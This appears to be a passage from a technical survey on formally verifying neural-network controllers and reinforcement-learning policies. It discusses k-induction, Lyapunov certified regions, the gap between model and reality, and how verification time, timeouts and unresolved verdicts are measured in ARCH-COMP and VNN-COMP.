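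A low share of starting states covered by a proof doesn't show that a policy is dangerous. For the 2D drone with moving obstacles, the same version of PPO had no starting states proved safe for 50 steps, yet 99.6% of ten million sampled starts were safe over that horizon.

The proofs for Wu and colleagues' controllers cover 80 of the 500 steps in a full execution for lane following and 15 (3%) for the 3D drone. The evidence for the remaining steps is statistical, with no violations in full executions from ten million sampled starts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weaker guarantee than an invariant set would give.

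### From k steps to every step

Bounded model checking checks all executions of up to k steps. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues built a tool for it called whiRL, described in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021). One test case was Aurora, a neural network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Aurora's input describes network conditions after its last ten decisions, and its output raises, holds or lowers the sending rate.

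For a safety property, whiRL asks a solver for states x₁ to x_k that satisfy

start(x₁) and step(x₁, x₂) and … and step(x_(k−1), x_k) and (bad(x₁) or … or bad(x_k)).

If no solution exists, the property holds for k steps, but a longer execution might still violate it.

Another property covers heavy packet loss with low delay. If the sender keeps sending at least twice as many packets as arrive, Aurora should eventually lower its rate. whiRL searches for a loop of states in which Aurora never does so, since the system could repeat such a loop forever. It found none for k up to 8. The searches took seconds for k up to 3 and hours for k = 7 and 8, but exceeded the 24-hour limit from k = 9, so longer loops remained possible.

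*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) removed the bound on execution length by using k-induction. Its tool, whiRL 2.0, searched for any k consecutive states, starting anywhere, in which Aurora faces heavy loss and does not lower its rate. For k = 5, it showed in about 4.5 hours that none exist. An execution in which heavy loss continued and Aurora never lowered its rate would contain five such states in a row, so no such execution is possible. The result also implies that Aurora lowers its rate at least once in every five decisions while heavy loss lasts.

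For an "always" property, k-induction needs two checks:

- No execution from a starting state reaches a bad state within its first k states.
- No sequence of k safe states, starting anywhere, leads to a bad state.

Together, the two checks rule out a first violation, because k safe states would have to come before it. If only the second check fails, the sequence it finds, which ends in a violation, may begin in a state that the policy never reaches. The property is then unresolved, and the verifier can try a larger k.

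A proof without a time limit may still cover few situations. Amir and colleagues proved that Pensieve, a network that chooses video quality, never selects the highest quality when downloads are slow. Eliyahu and colleagues had checked a similar property for videos of up to 36 seconds. The new proof has no limit on length, but it assumes that the buffer holds four seconds of video and that the last eight downloads all took the same time. That time was checked at intervals of 0.1 seconds between 4 and 15 seconds. Because the download times must be equal, the proof does not cover a connection that alternates between fast and slow.

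A proof also covers only the formula as written. The two whiRL papers disagree about whether Aurora eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions. With k = 2, the first reports a counterexample in which Aurora keeps lowering its rate, and the second reports a proof. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, also got different results for Aurora than whiRL did. They report that whiRL's authors confirmed a mistake, and they attribute it to an incorrectly encoded property.

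Yang and colleagues instead measure coverage by varying a number in the property and searching for the value at which the verdict changes. One property requires Aurora to lower its sending rate immediately under heavy loss with low delay. The original version applies when at least twice as many packets are sent as arrive, and whiRL found a counterexample. Yang and colleagues found that the property holds only when the ratio of packets sent to packets arriving is at least 50.11, which means about 98% of packets fail to arrive. They report the same threshold for lowering the rate eventually, which conflicts with the induction proof unless the two studies used different networks or checked different numbers of steps.

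### Certified regions

Another way to remove the time limit is to find an invariant set that contains S₀ and excludes every unsafe state. A Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, can supply such a set. If, for some number c, V decreases throughout the set of states where V ≤ c, except at the target, then executions that start in that set stay there and, under standard continuity conditions, settle at the target.

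Suppose a verifier shows that V = x² + y² decreases throughout a square that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. The largest set of the form "V is at most c" that fits inside the square is a disc of radius 1. Its area is 3.14, or 79% of the square's area of 4. The corners are excluded because the system could leave the square from there even while V decreases. For example, it could move from (0.95, 0.95) to (1.2, 0.5), which lowers V from 1.81 to 1.69 but takes the state outside the region the verifier checked.

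The true region of attraction may be larger than the certified one. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) gives an example with a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. A solver proved the Lyapunov conditions over a chosen domain. The set where V decreases was larger than any certified region that fits inside the domain. The paper takes this as a sign that the controller works from more states than the proof covers. This is plausible, but a decrease in V alone does not prove it, as the corners of the square show.

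A larger certified region may reflect a more thorough proof instead of a better policy. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) trains a controller and its Lyapunov function together, then extends the certified region beyond the original training domain without retraining either.

*Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) enlarges the region by adding a term for its size to the training objective. The paper also addresses a gap near the target, where V changes so little that solvers with a numerical tolerance may be unable to confirm that it decreases. A proof that leaves out this neighbourhood shows that executions get close to the target but not that they settle there. The iron-ball study covers the neighbourhood separately, using a stable linear approximation.

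Comparing volumes can mislead when systems have different numbers of dimensions. A box that spans 90% of the domain's width in every dimension fills 81% of a two-dimensional domain but only 28% of a twelve-dimensional one, such as the 3D drone's state space.

### The environment model

A closed-loop proof applies to a model of the environment. For example, VIPER's cart-pole proof used linearised mechanics, and Wu and colleagues' proofs apply to neural networks that approximate the motion of cars and drones.

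Small errors in a model can add up. Take a simplified system whose only state is the pole's angle. Suppose the model's prediction is wrong by at most e at each step, and one step of the closed loop multiplies the difference between two states by at most L. After t steps, the real angle differs from the model's by at most

e × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(t−1)).

With e = 0.0001 radians and L = 1.05, the error is at most 0.021 radians after 50 steps. A proof that the model's angle stays below 0.188 over those steps therefore also shows that the real angle stays below the limit of 0.2094. After 100 steps the possible error is 0.26, which is larger than the limit, so this argument can't extend a proof about the model to the real pole. If L is 0.95 instead, the error is at most 0.002 for any number of steps.

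*Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) describes earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, who learned unknown dynamics with a neural network, proved stability for the learned model, and used bounds of this kind to carry the result over to the true dynamics. Such an argument needs a bound on the model's error everywhere in the region. A low average error on test data is not enough, because the largest error may lie between the test points.

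The formula also fits decision trees poorly, because two almost identical states on either side of a split can lead to opposite actions, so a modest L may not exist. A verifier can instead widen the reachable set by e at every step before it applies the tree again.

Another risk is that training a model to be easy to verify may make it less faithful to the real system. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) trains models of robot dynamics to predict accurately and to have small certified reachable sets. Smaller sets make proofs easier, but only the accuracy requirement keeps the model close to the robot's actual behavior. If the model understates how far the robot's states can spread, a proof about the model may not apply to the robot.

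A discrete-time proof checks the state only at certain moments. A car at 20 metres per second moves 2 metres in 0.1 seconds, so it could clip the corner of an obstacle between two checks and still pass both. The proof must either include a safety margin that covers this movement or calculate all the states in between. VESPA uses discrete steps, as do Wu and colleagues. König and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Schilling and colleagues that follows tree policies in continuous time.

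**Disturbances.** A model can include wind or friction as an unknown term w with a stated limit, and the proof must hold for every w within that limit. Suppose that at each step a policy reduces the pole's lean by 10% and the wind adds at most 0.01 radians. A pole that starts upright never leans more than 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1 radians, which is safe. If the wind can add 0.03 radians, the bound rises to 0.3 and the pole may fall. The proof for the 0.01 limit is still correct, but it doesn't cover the stronger wind.

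The Aurora proofs assume much less about the environment. In the model, the record of past conditions shifts by one place at each step, and the new entry can take any value that the property allows. The model therefore includes sequences that no real network would produce, so a counterexample may be impossible in practice. But a proof holds for every real network whose conditions stay within the stated ranges.

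### Verification and trials of a real robot

In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to reach a goal among obstacles, then tested the policy at every state along its recorded paths. A verifier computed the range of speeds and turning rates the policy could output if each input were wrong by up to 0.01. The researchers took the lowest, middle and highest speed and turning rate and simulated all nine combinations for one control interval. A state passed if no combination led to a collision.

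He and colleagues state that the formal guarantee covers only the ranges of the commands. The collision check samples nine actions from those ranges, looks one decision ahead, and assumes ideal wheel motion and a known map of the obstacles. The "safety rate" is the share of recorded states that pass this check, which is different from the share of starting states with a closed-loop proof.

The researchers then ran 500 trials with a physical robot in a laboratory laid out like the simulation.

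| | Simulation | Real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collided | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| States that passed | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| States that passed, in executions that ended in a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |

Collisions became almost five times as frequent, while the safety rate hardly changed. He and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to physical deployment problems, including sensor noise and delays between a command and the robot's movement. Their check does not model these delays. Averaging over states also hides rare problems, because a path had about 90 states on average and a problem in one of them is enough for a collision.

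Comparing policies also showed that a higher safety rate did not always mean fewer collisions. In simulation, a policy trained without any safety constraint had a safety rate of 98.4% and collided in 15.0% of executions. RCPO, a safety-constrained method, had a lower safety rate of 97.4% but collided in only 4.0%. Each method had only five training runs, so some of this may be noise. He and colleagues' own policy had the highest safety rate and the lowest collision rate.

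### What a proof implies for the real system

A safety proof on a model carries over to the real system if every real execution is also a possible execution of the model. This requires that:

- the real system starts in S₀;
- at every step, the real next state is one that the model allows;
- sensor errors stay within the limits that the proof assumes;
- the deployed policy behaves like the verified one.

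The first proof cannot establish these conditions because they concern the physical system, but measurements can provide evidence for them. Suppose engineers record 10,000 independent real steps, and the model allows the next state every time. By the 3/N rule, they can be 95% confident that at most 0.03% of steps under the same conditions fall outside the model. At a rate of 0.03%, an execution of 200 steps has about a 6% chance of including at least one such step. After that step the proof no longer applies, although the system may remain safe.

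Allowing for larger errors and disturbances makes it less likely that a real step falls outside the model. It also enlarges the reachable sets, so the verifier may be able to prove the property only over fewer steps or for a smaller share of the starting states.

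## Verification time

Verification time is how long a verifier takes to reach a verdict on a property or a stated set of properties. It limits how large a policy engineers can check and how often they can repeat the check after retraining. A proof that covers more steps or starting states usually takes longer to produce.

### What the clock includes

Two papers can report different verification times for the same run, depending on which steps they count. Suppose a verifier takes 5 seconds to start, 2 to translate the network and the property into its own format, 1 to compute a first set of bounds, and 12 to refine them by splitting the inputs into smaller boxes. The verification time is 20 seconds if everything counts, but 13 if the clock starts after the translation.

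Wall-clock time is the time from start to finish. Processor time is the total time all processor cores spend working. If the refinement keeps eight cores busy for its 12 seconds and the remaining 8 seconds use one core, the processor time is 8 × 12 + 8 = 104 seconds. Wall-clock time shows how long an engineer waits, while processor time is closer to what the run costs.

Start-up time matters most when the checks are short. If a tool takes 5 seconds to start and 0.1 seconds to check each property, checking 1,000 properties takes 5,100 seconds when it restarts before every property and 105 seconds when it starts only once.

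A failed check may lead to retraining and another check. Some papers report the time for one such round and others the total over all rounds, so their figures are not comparable.

### Timeouts and averages

Most experiments set a time limit, because a verifier can run for days on a hard property. How an experiment handles properties that reach the limit can change which tool looks faster.

Suppose two tools try the same ten properties with a limit of 100 seconds per property. Tool A solves nine of them in 10 seconds each and runs out of time on the tenth. Tool B solves the same nine in 12 seconds each and the tenth in 80 seconds.

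| Measure | Tool A | Tool B | Better tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over solved properties | 10 s | 18.8 s | A |
| Average over the nine that both solved | 10 s | 12 s | A |
| Properties solved | 9 | 10 | B |
| PAR-2 | 29 s | 18.8 s | B |

The average over solved properties makes B look worse for solving the hardest one. PAR-2, short for "penalised average runtime", corrects this by counting each failure as twice the time limit:

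PAR-2 = (time on solved properties + 2 × limit × number of failures) / number of properties.

For A, this gives (90 + 200) / 10 = 29 seconds. For B, which has no failures, it is the ordinary average.

The factor of two is a convention, and the ranking can depend on the time limit. With a limit of 50 seconds, B would also fail on the tenth property, and the scores would be 19 for A and 20.8 for B. PAR-2 also gives the same penalty to a tool that stops after 5 seconds without a verdict and one that runs to the limit, although the quick failure leaves time to try another tool.

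### Cactus plots

A cactus plot shows all of a tool's solving times instead of one average. The horizontal axis counts the solved properties, ordered from fastest to slowest, and the vertical axis shows either the time for each property or the running total. A lower curve means a faster tool, and a curve that extends further right means the tool solved more properties.

If the plot shows running totals, tool A's curve ends at nine properties and 90 seconds. Tool B's curve reaches 108 seconds at nine properties and continues to 188 seconds at ten.

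The plot sorts each tool's times separately, so the fifth point on one curve may represent a different property from the fifth point on another. Two tools could have identical curves without solving any property in common. Running both would then solve twice as many properties as running either alone, which the plot doesn't show.

The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues uses running totals to compare verifiers on step-wise properties about robustness to sensor noise. The policies are ReLU networks for ACAS Xu, cart-pole, lunar landing and Dubin's rejoin. Many tools perform similarly on ACAS Xu, but on the other tasks bound propagation outperforms exact solvers as the number of properties grows. The survey highlights α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl as tools that scale well.

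The gap between two tools' running totals can widen even if the slower tool is not especially slow on hard properties. If one tool always takes 0.5 seconds per property and another always takes 2, the gap grows from 1.5 seconds after one property to 150 seconds after 100, but the ratio of the totals stays at four.

α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation with branch and bound, and the survey classes it as complete when the branching is exhaustive. The result therefore does not mean that a verifier must give up completeness to be fast.

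### Closed-loop times in ARCH-COMP

The survey has no similar comparison for closed-loop verification and says that the field lacks standard benchmarks. The nearest equivalent is an annual competition, ARCH-COMP, which has a category (AINNCS) for neural networks that control physical systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its latest edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The report mentions reinforcement learning only for the spacecraft-docking and robot-navigation controllers. Several of the other controllers learned by imitating a conventional controller, but the verification problem is the same.

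These are some of the times in seconds. A dash means that the tool has no listed result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cart on a spring (TORA), ReLU controller | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 | – |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | Unresolved after 5.6 | 67.3 | 824.7 | – |
| Quadrotor | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | Unresolved after 9.5 | – |
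| Robot navigation, standard controller | 411.6 | 134.9 | Not proved | – |
| Robot navigation, robust controller | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 | 32.6 |

No tool is always the fastest. Average time over solved instances can also be misleading, because failing on a slow instance lowers the average. CROWN-Reach settled 21 instances in an average of 178 seconds, but if it had failed on the quadrotor, its average would have been 13 seconds.

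Some of the times are not directly comparable because the tools solved different problems. In the benchmarks, a controller holds each command until its next decision, for example for 0.1 seconds. immrax instead models the command as changing continuously. On a single-pendulum benchmark, immrax found a violation in 0.03 seconds, while the other three tools proved the property for the original system.

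Some reported verification times are for starting sets smaller than the original benchmark's. JuliaReach could not prove the quadrotor property for the full set, but proved it in about 10 seconds for a set 1% as wide in each of six dimensions, which is a trillionth of the volume. The competition lists CORA as successful on the cart-pole benchmark in 227 seconds, with an asterisk. CORA's starting set was 40% as wide as the original in each of four dimensions, or 2.6% of the volume.

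The *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026) describes how the organisers make verification times more comparable. Each team uploads its tool with a file that specifies all the software it needs. A server then runs the tool in a container, an isolated environment built from that file, and archives the code and results. All four AINNCS tools ran on the same server, which has a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory.

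Running tools on identical hardware doesn't make their verification times fully comparable. JuliaReach split the starting set for TORA into 240 boxes and checked them one after another in 66 seconds. If the same work were spread perfectly over 64 cores, it would take just over 1 second. CROWN-Reach and immrax can use a graphics processor, but the server's specification doesn't list one. Sasaki and colleagues add that programming languages differ in efficiency.

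The times also exclude tuning. Teams know the benchmarks in advance, and CORA's team adjusted its settings for each one. Holzinger and Ladner warn that outside users lack the expertise to do this and usually keep the default settings. The organisers tried secret benchmarks in another category, for systems with simpler dynamics, to see how tools perform without tuning.

**Changes from 2025.** The 2025 edition had the same 12 benchmarks and a fifth tool, NNV. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, noted slight speed gains for CORA and NNV that year, whereas *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* had recorded gains of up to tenfold a year earlier. In 2026, the largest change was in JuliaReach:

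| Benchmark | JuliaReach, 2025 | JuliaReach, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU controller | 232 s | 66 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 40 min | 14 min |
| Single pendulum | 11 s | 4 s |
| Unicycle | 16 s | 7 s |

JuliaReach's developers had rewritten its supporting libraries, partly because recent changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code. The other three tools took about as long as in 2025, and the verdicts of all four hardly changed. The speed-up therefore let JuliaReach complete existing proofs in less time but did not help it settle harder problems.

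### What makes a property slow to check

Verification time depends on the network's size and architecture. Each additional ReLU can double the number of cases in an exact check. The competition's controllers are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. Exact methods for ReLU networks assume the network is piecewise linear, and Marzari and colleagues point out that attention and softmax in transformers violate this assumption.

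Splitting a box in half along every input dimension produces exponentially more boxes as dimensions are added, from 16 for cart-pole's four dimensions to 4,096 for the quadrotor's twelve. Tools therefore split only where it helps. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting set along four dimensions, into 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 parts, and still took almost an hour.

A longer horizon increases verification time because each decision adds another pass through the network and another chance for the bounds to loosen. In the Aurora study, a few extra steps increased verification time from seconds to hours. The competition's cart-pole benchmark involves 500 decisions, one every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, and most tools could not solve it.

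**Size of the input set and safety margin.** A property that is only just true takes longer to prove, because the verifier needs tighter bounds. Suppose the true safety margin is at least m everywhere in a cube of width W. For a box of width w, the verifier's lower bound on the margin is too low by c × w, where c is a constant. The verifier can then prove a box safe only if w is below m/c, so covering a cube with d dimensions takes about

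(c × W / m)^d boxes.

In d dimensions, halving the margin or doubling the cube's width multiplies the number of boxes by 2^d, which is 16 in four dimensions. If the margin is small only in one corner, branch and bound needs small boxes only there.

False properties can be quick to refute when violations are common. For example, JuliaReach refuted the property of a second double-pendulum controller in 0.4 seconds by starting from the highest value in every dimension. The slowest properties to settle tend to be barely true or barely false, because proofs then need very small boxes and counterexamples are rare.

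### Two policies for the same task

Verification time also depends on how the policy was trained. The competition's two navigation controllers have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and must satisfy the same specification. The standard controller was trained on individual states, while the robust one was trained on sets of states to make it less sensitive to small changes in its input.

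CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the standard one, and CROWN-Reach verified it six times faster. CROWN-Reach took a third of CORA's time on the standard controller but ten times as long on the robust one.

A verifier's speed on one kind of policy can be a poor guide to its speed on another. The type of policy affected verification time in VIPER's comparison with Reluplex.

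Sasaki and colleagues do not report training times or returns for the navigation controllers, so it is unclear whether the faster verification required longer training or lowered returns. Two methods that verify policies during training provide some evidence on this question.

### Trainify

Jin, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Trainify*, made policies easier to verify by changing what the network receives as input. Trainify divides the state space into boxes and gives the network the edges of the current box instead of the exact state, so the policy takes the same action everywhere in a box. It then repeats these steps:

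1. Train the policy.
2. Run the network once for each reachable box to find its action, and compute a range that contains every possible next state.
3. Link the box to every other box that this range touches. The links form a finite graph.
4. Check the property on the graph with a model checker.
5. If the property fails, split the boxes where it failed and return to step 1.

In mountain car, a box might cover positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02. The next position is the old position plus the velocity, so it lies between 0 and 0.22. Trainify links the box to every box that overlaps this range and the corresponding range of velocities. The real car may be unable to follow some of these links, so a failure in the graph can be a false alarm. Trainify splits the box anyway, which may require extra rounds.

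Jin and colleagues compared their policies with ordinarily trained ones, which they checked with the reachability tool Verisig 2.0. B1 is a small test system with two state variables. Where the researchers checked two properties, these figures are for the one that requires reaching the target.

| Task | Network (layers × neurons) | Trainify, verification per round | Ordinary training, verification by Verisig 2.0 |
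|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 × 16 | 26.8 s | 45.5 s |
| Mountain car | 2 × 200 | 29.1 s | 3,709 s |
| B1 | 2 × 20 | 89.0 s | 4.6 s |
| B1 | 2 × 100 | 66 s | 28.2 s |
| TORA | 3 × 100 | 1,132 s | 1,271 s |
| TORA | 3 × 200 | 1,242 s | 6,829 s |

Trainify's verification time depends on the number of boxes. Network size hardly affects it, because the verifier only uses the network's output for each box. Cart-pole took 3,266 seconds per round, while a pendulum with a larger network took 1.2 seconds.

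Trainify's policies earned at least as much reward as the ordinary ones in eight of ten comparisons and slightly less in the other two. In simulation, Trainify's policies had no violations, while the ordinary policies had 12 in cart-pole and 27 and 23 in another small system, B2. Trainify also proved all 16 combinations of network and property. Verisig proved eight for the ordinary policies, but it did not support the properties in six of the others, so those six give little evidence about the policies.

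The times are averages per round, and Jin and colleagues do not give the number of rounds. With the smaller mountain-car network, one round of training and verification with Trainify takes 333 seconds (306 + 27), compared with 343 seconds (297 + 46) for ordinary training followed by Verisig, so Trainify is faster only if it succeeds in the first round. With the larger network, one round takes 482 seconds, compared with 4,150 for ordinary training and Verisig, so Trainify would be faster if it needed up to eight rounds.

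### Reintrainer

Reintrainer, a training method by Yang and colleagues, changes the reward but keeps the ordinary network input. It subtracts a penalty when the policy violates the property. Between periods of training, their verifier, Reinfier, checks the policy. If the property fails, Reinfier looks for the closest weaker version that holds. For example, if an output should always be above 0 but Reinfier can prove only that it is above −5, the gap is 5. A larger gap leads to a larger penalty in the next round.

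Finding the gap takes several verifier calls. For example, locating the value −5 between −10 and 0 to within 0.1 by repeated halving takes about seven calls. Yang and colleagues report a total time that includes training, verification and the analysis used to set penalties, but do not list verification time separately.

This table gives the total time for each method and whether the final policy satisfied the property. The times for ordinary training do not include a final check.

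| Task | Ordinary training | Trainify | Reintrainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 197 s, violated | 443 s, violated | 878 s, proved |
| Cart-pole | 60 s, violated | 153 s, violated | 192 s, proved |
| Pendulum | 150 s, proved | 5,923 s, proved | 809 s, proved |
| B1 | 80 s, proved | 304 s, proved | 84 s, proved |
| B2 | 54 s, proved | 25 s, proved | 140 s, proved |
| TORA, 3 × 100 network | 33 s, violated | 716 s, violated | 491 s, proved |
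| TORA, 3 × 200 network | 48 s, violated | 797 s, violated | 751 s, proved |

Reintrainer took between 1.05 and 16 times as long as ordinary training, but it was the only method whose policies all satisfied their properties. Trainify's policies for mountain car and cart-pole did not satisfy theirs, so its shorter times on those tasks do not count as times to a verified policy. On the pendulum, B1 and B2, ordinary training already produced policies that passed, so the extra time was unnecessary for safety.

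The two studies conflict on TORA. Jin and colleagues proved that both of their networks stay within a safe region, and Verisig proved the same for the ordinary ones. Yang and colleagues report that both kinds of policy violate what appears to be the same requirement. They trained their own copies and may have checked a different number of steps. Most of the other properties they checked differ from those in the Trainify paper.

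Reintrainer and ordinary training tie on reward in cart-pole and TORA, although Yang and colleagues say that Reintrainer does significantly better in every case. On mountain car, the average rewards over 100 episodes were −101.9 and −103.8, with standard deviations of 7.4 and 9.4, so the difference could be noise. Reintrainer's lead is clearly larger than the sampling error only on B1, at −119.1 against −122.0. Its advantage over Trainify on the pendulum is much larger, at −133 against −329.

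Verifying during training did not consistently make training safer. On mountain car, Reintrainer had 96 violations, compared with 117 for ordinary training and 668 for Trainify. On the pendulum, it had 400, compared with 68 for ordinary training and 27 for Trainify. Yang and colleagues consider the violations acceptable because they helped the final policy satisfy the property. That argument holds in a simulator, but not on equipment that a violation could damage.

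### Total time to a verified policy

When the goal is to produce a new policy, the fairest measure is usually the total time for training and verification, including failed attempts. Suppose one attempt takes T minutes to train and V to verify, and passes with probability p. If attempts are independent and a failed policy is thrown away, the expected total is

(T + V) / p.

If training takes an hour, checking takes 10 minutes and a policy has a 20% chance of passing, the expected total time to get a verified policy is 70 / 0.2 = 350 minutes. A method that trains for three hours, has the same 10-minute check and passes 90% of the time needs 190 / 0.9 ≈ 211 minutes, even though each attempt takes longer.

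On real equipment, the number of training steps may matter more than computing time. Reintrainer used 100,000 steps on mountain car and Trainify used 630,000. At 50 steps a second, a physical car would need about 33 minutes for Reintrainer's training and 3.5 hours for Trainify's. That difference is larger than the 435 seconds that Trainify saved in the simulator.

Verification time alone is the better measure when the policy already exists, or when the purpose is to compare verifiers. It also becomes more important when a policy has many properties to verify. If policy G takes 10 minutes to train and 60 to verify per property, and policy H takes 100 to train and 1 to verify, the total for one property is 70 minutes for G and 101 for H. For ten properties, the total is 610 minutes for G and 110 for H.

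## Unresolved properties and wrong verdicts

A short verification time is of little use if the verifier leaves many properties unresolved or gets some wrong. Most of the evidence on both problems comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers. Its tasks mostly involve checking step-wise properties, and its networks include image classifiers as well as controllers.

### Why properties stay unresolved

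| Cause | Does more time help? | What else helps? |
|---|---|---|
| The time limit runs out | Yes, if the verifier is complete | Faster hardware, tighter bounds |
| Memory runs out | No | More memory, or a method that stores less |
| The bounds are too loose, and the verifier does not refine them | No | Tighter bounds, or splitting the problem into cases |
| The verifier does not support the network or property | No | New code, or another verifier |

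Even where a longer time limit helps, it may not help much, because the worst-case work doubles with each extra ReLU. A limit ten times as long covers only about three more ReLUs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes a test of α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 properties, or 5%, which adds up to about 35 days of computing without a verdict. The share of timeouts ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks.

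VESPA's cart-pole proofs often ran out of memory. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the 2026 competition, leaves properties unresolved when its bounds are too loose. It searches for a counterexample, then tries two ways of computing bounds, and stops if neither settles the property, so running it for longer would not change the result.

Some properties go unresolved simply because a tool does not support them. Agate, another 2026 entrant, could not read properties containing a strict inequality. SobolBox, which looks for violations by sampling, returns "unresolved" for any network with more than 21,201 inputs. Papers should therefore list unresolved properties by cause, along with the time and memory limits.

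### The share of properties that hold

Suppose a verifier checks 200 properties of a policy. It proves 150, finds counterexamples to 20 and leaves 30 unresolved. At least 150 properties hold and at most 180 do, so the true share is between 75% and 90%. In general,

proved / total ≤ true share ≤ (total − violated) / total.

This interval's width is the unresolved share, here 15%. Unlike a confidence interval, the interval involves no sampling. If the verifier is sound and its counterexamples are genuine, the true share must lie within it.

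Some papers drop the unresolved properties, which would give 150 / 170 = 88%. This figure is representative of all the properties only if the unresolved ones hold as often as the others. But the unresolved ones are not a random sample, because they tend to be harder and a verifier may be much better at proving properties than at refuting them. Counting them as violations gives 75%, which counts the verifier's failure to resolve a property as a failure of the policy.

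Results from the 2026 competition show how large these errors can be. Each row here covers the same 186 ACAS Xu properties.

| Verifier | Proved | Violated | Unresolved | Interval | Unresolved dropped | Unresolved counted as violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 94 | 29–80% | 59% | 29% |
| n2v | 80 | 38 | 68 | 43–80% | 68% | 43% |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 9 | 70–75% | 73% | 70% |
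| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Dropping the unresolved ones makes the share of properties that hold appear to rise from 59% to 75% as the verifier improves, even though the networks are identical. All four intervals contain the true value.

Dropping unresolved properties can also make networks look too safe. On a set of networks that predict how long aircraft parts will last, the verifier CORA proved 45 properties and left the other 17 unresolved. If those 17 are dropped, the share of properties that hold is 100%. Other tools found counterexamples to all 17, so the true share is 73%.

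Combining verdicts from several sound verifiers property by property narrows the interval whenever one tool settles a property that another could not. But a false proof can make the lower end too high. If 4 of the 150 proofs in the first example are wrong, the share of properties that hold could be as low as 73%.

### When guessing pays

VNN-COMP's scoring discourages wrong verdicts. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give these rules:

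- A correct verdict, whether "proved" or "violated", earns 10 points.
- An unresolved property earns 0, whatever the cause.
- A wrong verdict costs 150 points.
- Speed earns nothing, as long as the tool finishes within the time limit.

The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and add up each tool's scores across the benchmarks. Unlike PAR-2, this total doesn't depend on how long a tool took on the properties it solved.

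Suppose a tool has not settled a property but thinks that it holds with probability p. Reporting "proved" earns 10 points with probability p and loses 150 otherwise, so guessing pays if

10p − 150(1 − p) > 0, or p > 150 / 160 = 93.75%.

If a false proof does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, reporting a proof is worthwhile only when the probability that it is correct exceeds c / (c + 1). For a policy that controls a real aircraft, c might be far above 15. At c = 1,000, the probability would have to exceed 99.9%.

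The real threshold in the competition is lower, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. A false proof therefore goes unpunished unless another tool finds one. If that happens with probability d, guessing "proved" pays when

p > 1 − 1 / (16d).

With d = 50%, the threshold falls to 87.5%. If d is below 1/16, guessing always raises the expected score, even for a property that is almost certainly false.

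In rough outline, SobolBox samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports "proved" if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer calls such verdicts "high-confidence but unsound" because the true range may be wider.

### How a millionth changed the results in 2025

Checking a counterexample takes only one run of the network, but in 2025 the organisers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another.

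The cause is floating-point arithmetic. Computers round after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each step rounds back down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different processors and software libraries add a network's terms in different orders. A forbidden action that scores 0.0000003 above the best allowed action on the verifier's machine may therefore score 0.0000002 below it on the organisers'.

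Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results. The first accepts a counterexample only if it violates the property with zero tolerance when the organisers run it. The second allows a tolerance of one millionth. Wrong verdicts here include reported violations without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Wrong, no tolerance | Wrong, with tolerance | Score, no tolerance | Score, with tolerance |
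|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 987.2 | 954.6 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 796.4 | 697.3 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 740.3 | 740.8 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 593.3 | 529.0 |

With the tolerance, newly accepted counterexamples overturned 382 of SobolBox's 1,122 "proved" verdicts, raising its wrong verdicts from 55 to 437. NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place. All the changes came from overturned "proved" verdicts, and the number of violations credited to each tool stayed the same.

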